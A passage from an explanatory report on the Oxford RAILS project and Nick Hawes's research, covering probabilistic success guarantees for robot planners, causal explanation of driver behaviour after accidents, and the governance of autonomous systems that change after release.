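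The report recommends combining verification methods. In a study of a robot handing table legs to a person, researchers used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements in the others. The report also recommends stating what each component assumes and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Hawes's guarantees would fit this format well. A planner could assume that each route's chance of success lies within a given range and guarantee a mission success rate of at least 0.88. A monitor could then compare the robot's record with that range and warn the operator if the record falls outside it.

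### Governance

RAILS does not seem to have published a final report, so its findings on systems that change after release come from a workshop, a podcast and technical papers.

The workshop took place in June 2022, after the team had interviewed experts about responsibility. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Responsible AI*, one theme was that the public expects machines not to make mistakes, while designers know that they will. In Britain's Post Office scandal, hundreds of sub-postmasters ended up in court because people believed the accounting software could not be wrong. If people expect the same perfection from driverless cars, early accidents could destroy trust in them. The team wanted to make driverless cars "boring" on the model of aviation, where companies admit errors, staff can report failures without blame, and the public accepts some risk.

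Hawes's guarantees suit this attitude because stating a probability of success below 1 makes clear in advance that the robot will sometimes fail. A regulator can also ask the operator to explain why a robot has succeeded much less often than guaranteed.

A success rate alone does not distinguish minor failures from dangerous ones. The simulated office robot's success rate was 0.729, but every failure came from a closed door and none from blocking the fire exit. A robot with a success rate of 0.99 could be far more dangerous if its failures were collisions. Farrell and colleagues define risk as the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability, so a regulator needs separate figures for different kinds of failure. The University of Oxford's description of RAILS also mentions two harms that would not appear in any mission's results, the environmental footprint of autonomous systems and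 the disadvantages they may bring to some social groups.

Another question is how safe an autonomous system needs to be. The RAILS workshop discussed the possibility that very high safety standards would make driverless cars too expensive for most people, including the elderly and disabled people they are supposed to help. A planner can estimate how much longer missions would take under a stricter limit, or how many would be refused, but choosing the limit is a political decision.

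#### Responsibility after an accident

An investigator needs to explain a single crash, but a success probability describes many possible events. The paper that Hawes co-wrote with RAILS funding describes software that can explain a single event. If a red car overtakes and a green car slows down, for example, the software first simulates other things the green driver could have done and works out which priorities, such as keeping a safe distance or going faster, best account for the driver's choice. It then plans for the green driver twice, once in the actual traffic and once in a simulation where the red car does not overtake. If the two plans differ by more than a set threshold, the software identifies the overtaking as the reason the green car slowed down. It can also give the green driver's likely motive.

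Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes from overhead footage of German motorways, where it did notably better than their earlier reward-based method. The test counted two cars close together in the same lane as affecting each other, without specifying which affected which. A correct answer therefore shows that the software found a link, but not that it correctly identified which driver was the cause or what the motive was.

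Even a correct causal explanation would not settle blame. Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, use the legal "but-for" test, under which a driver's action caused a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. In their example, one car overtakes while an oncoming car accelerates, and the crash would not have happened without both actions. They leave each driver's share of the blame to the law. Abeywickrama and colleagues believe the vast majority of failures begin with the people and organisations behind a system, and they want regulators to start by mapping who is responsible for what.

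#### Keeping a guarantee up to date

Guarantees can also go out of date, and in the 2023 podcast with Riley, Kunze described RAILS research on whether the safety argument for a vehicle still holds after its software or surroundings change. The team was also working on a driving test for autonomous vehicles and an index that would score machine-learning models on robustness, transparency and environmental impact. It is unclear how far these plans got. In the same episode, Habli said he could not prove a system safe, only offer an argument and the evidence for it.

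Hawes's planners could supply some of that evidence. Solving a model the size of the Milton Keynes one takes seconds, so an operator could recalculate the guarantee whenever the statistics changed. The rest of the safety argument, such as why the model includes the right hazards, would still need human review.

Learning during a mission is harder to regulate. Responsible Ai UK reports that defence and security organisations forbid systems from learning during operation, to keep accountability clear. That could rule out the group's Bayes-adaptive planners, which revise their estimates as the robot works. An exception may be justified, because the designer fixes the rule for revising the estimates in advance and can test it before release.

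The network's other lessons from TAS and similar programmes are mostly about practice. Researchers and governments broadly agree on principles such as transparency and accountability, but companies struggle to turn them into daily procedures. Many organisations deploy AI without a plan for continued evaluation. Responsible Ai UK recommends monitoring systems throughout their lives, as drug regulators do with medicines. It warns that new rules or standards take three to five years, while the technology advances in bursts of six to twelve months. It also wants public bodies to publish the results of failed trials. The JET paper is a good example of this openness because Hawes's group counted and explained every human intervention.

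### Hawes's public statements

Hawes discussed the risks of AI in *Oxford Robotics Institute director discusses the truth about AI and robotics* (Ali, 2025), an interview that The Robot Report published on 28 September 2025. Ali interviewed him for a speakers' agency and asked mostly about business. Hawes said that people do not yet know how to use AI very well, and he named copyright and energy use as concerns. He thought developers were getting better at dealing with invented answers and unpredictability, partly by restricting language models to narrow tasks.

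He also said that few AI systems could plan and coordinate a series of separate tasks, such as booking a holiday. AI agents have since become much better at this. His main message was that robots and AI are tools with limits, and that people should not credit them with capabilities or identities they do not have.

That is close to the programme's concern about misplaced trust, but he did not discuss verification, the regulation of robots or how to make them trustworthy. He was not asked about these topics, so the omission is weak evidence of his views. His papers come closer to addressing them. The 2019 planning paper treats performance guarantees as a condition of safe deployment, and the 2025 paper with Howard and Kunze calls transparency and explainability important features of responsible autonomous vehicles. Hawes wrote both papers with others, and neither proposes a rule for regulators.
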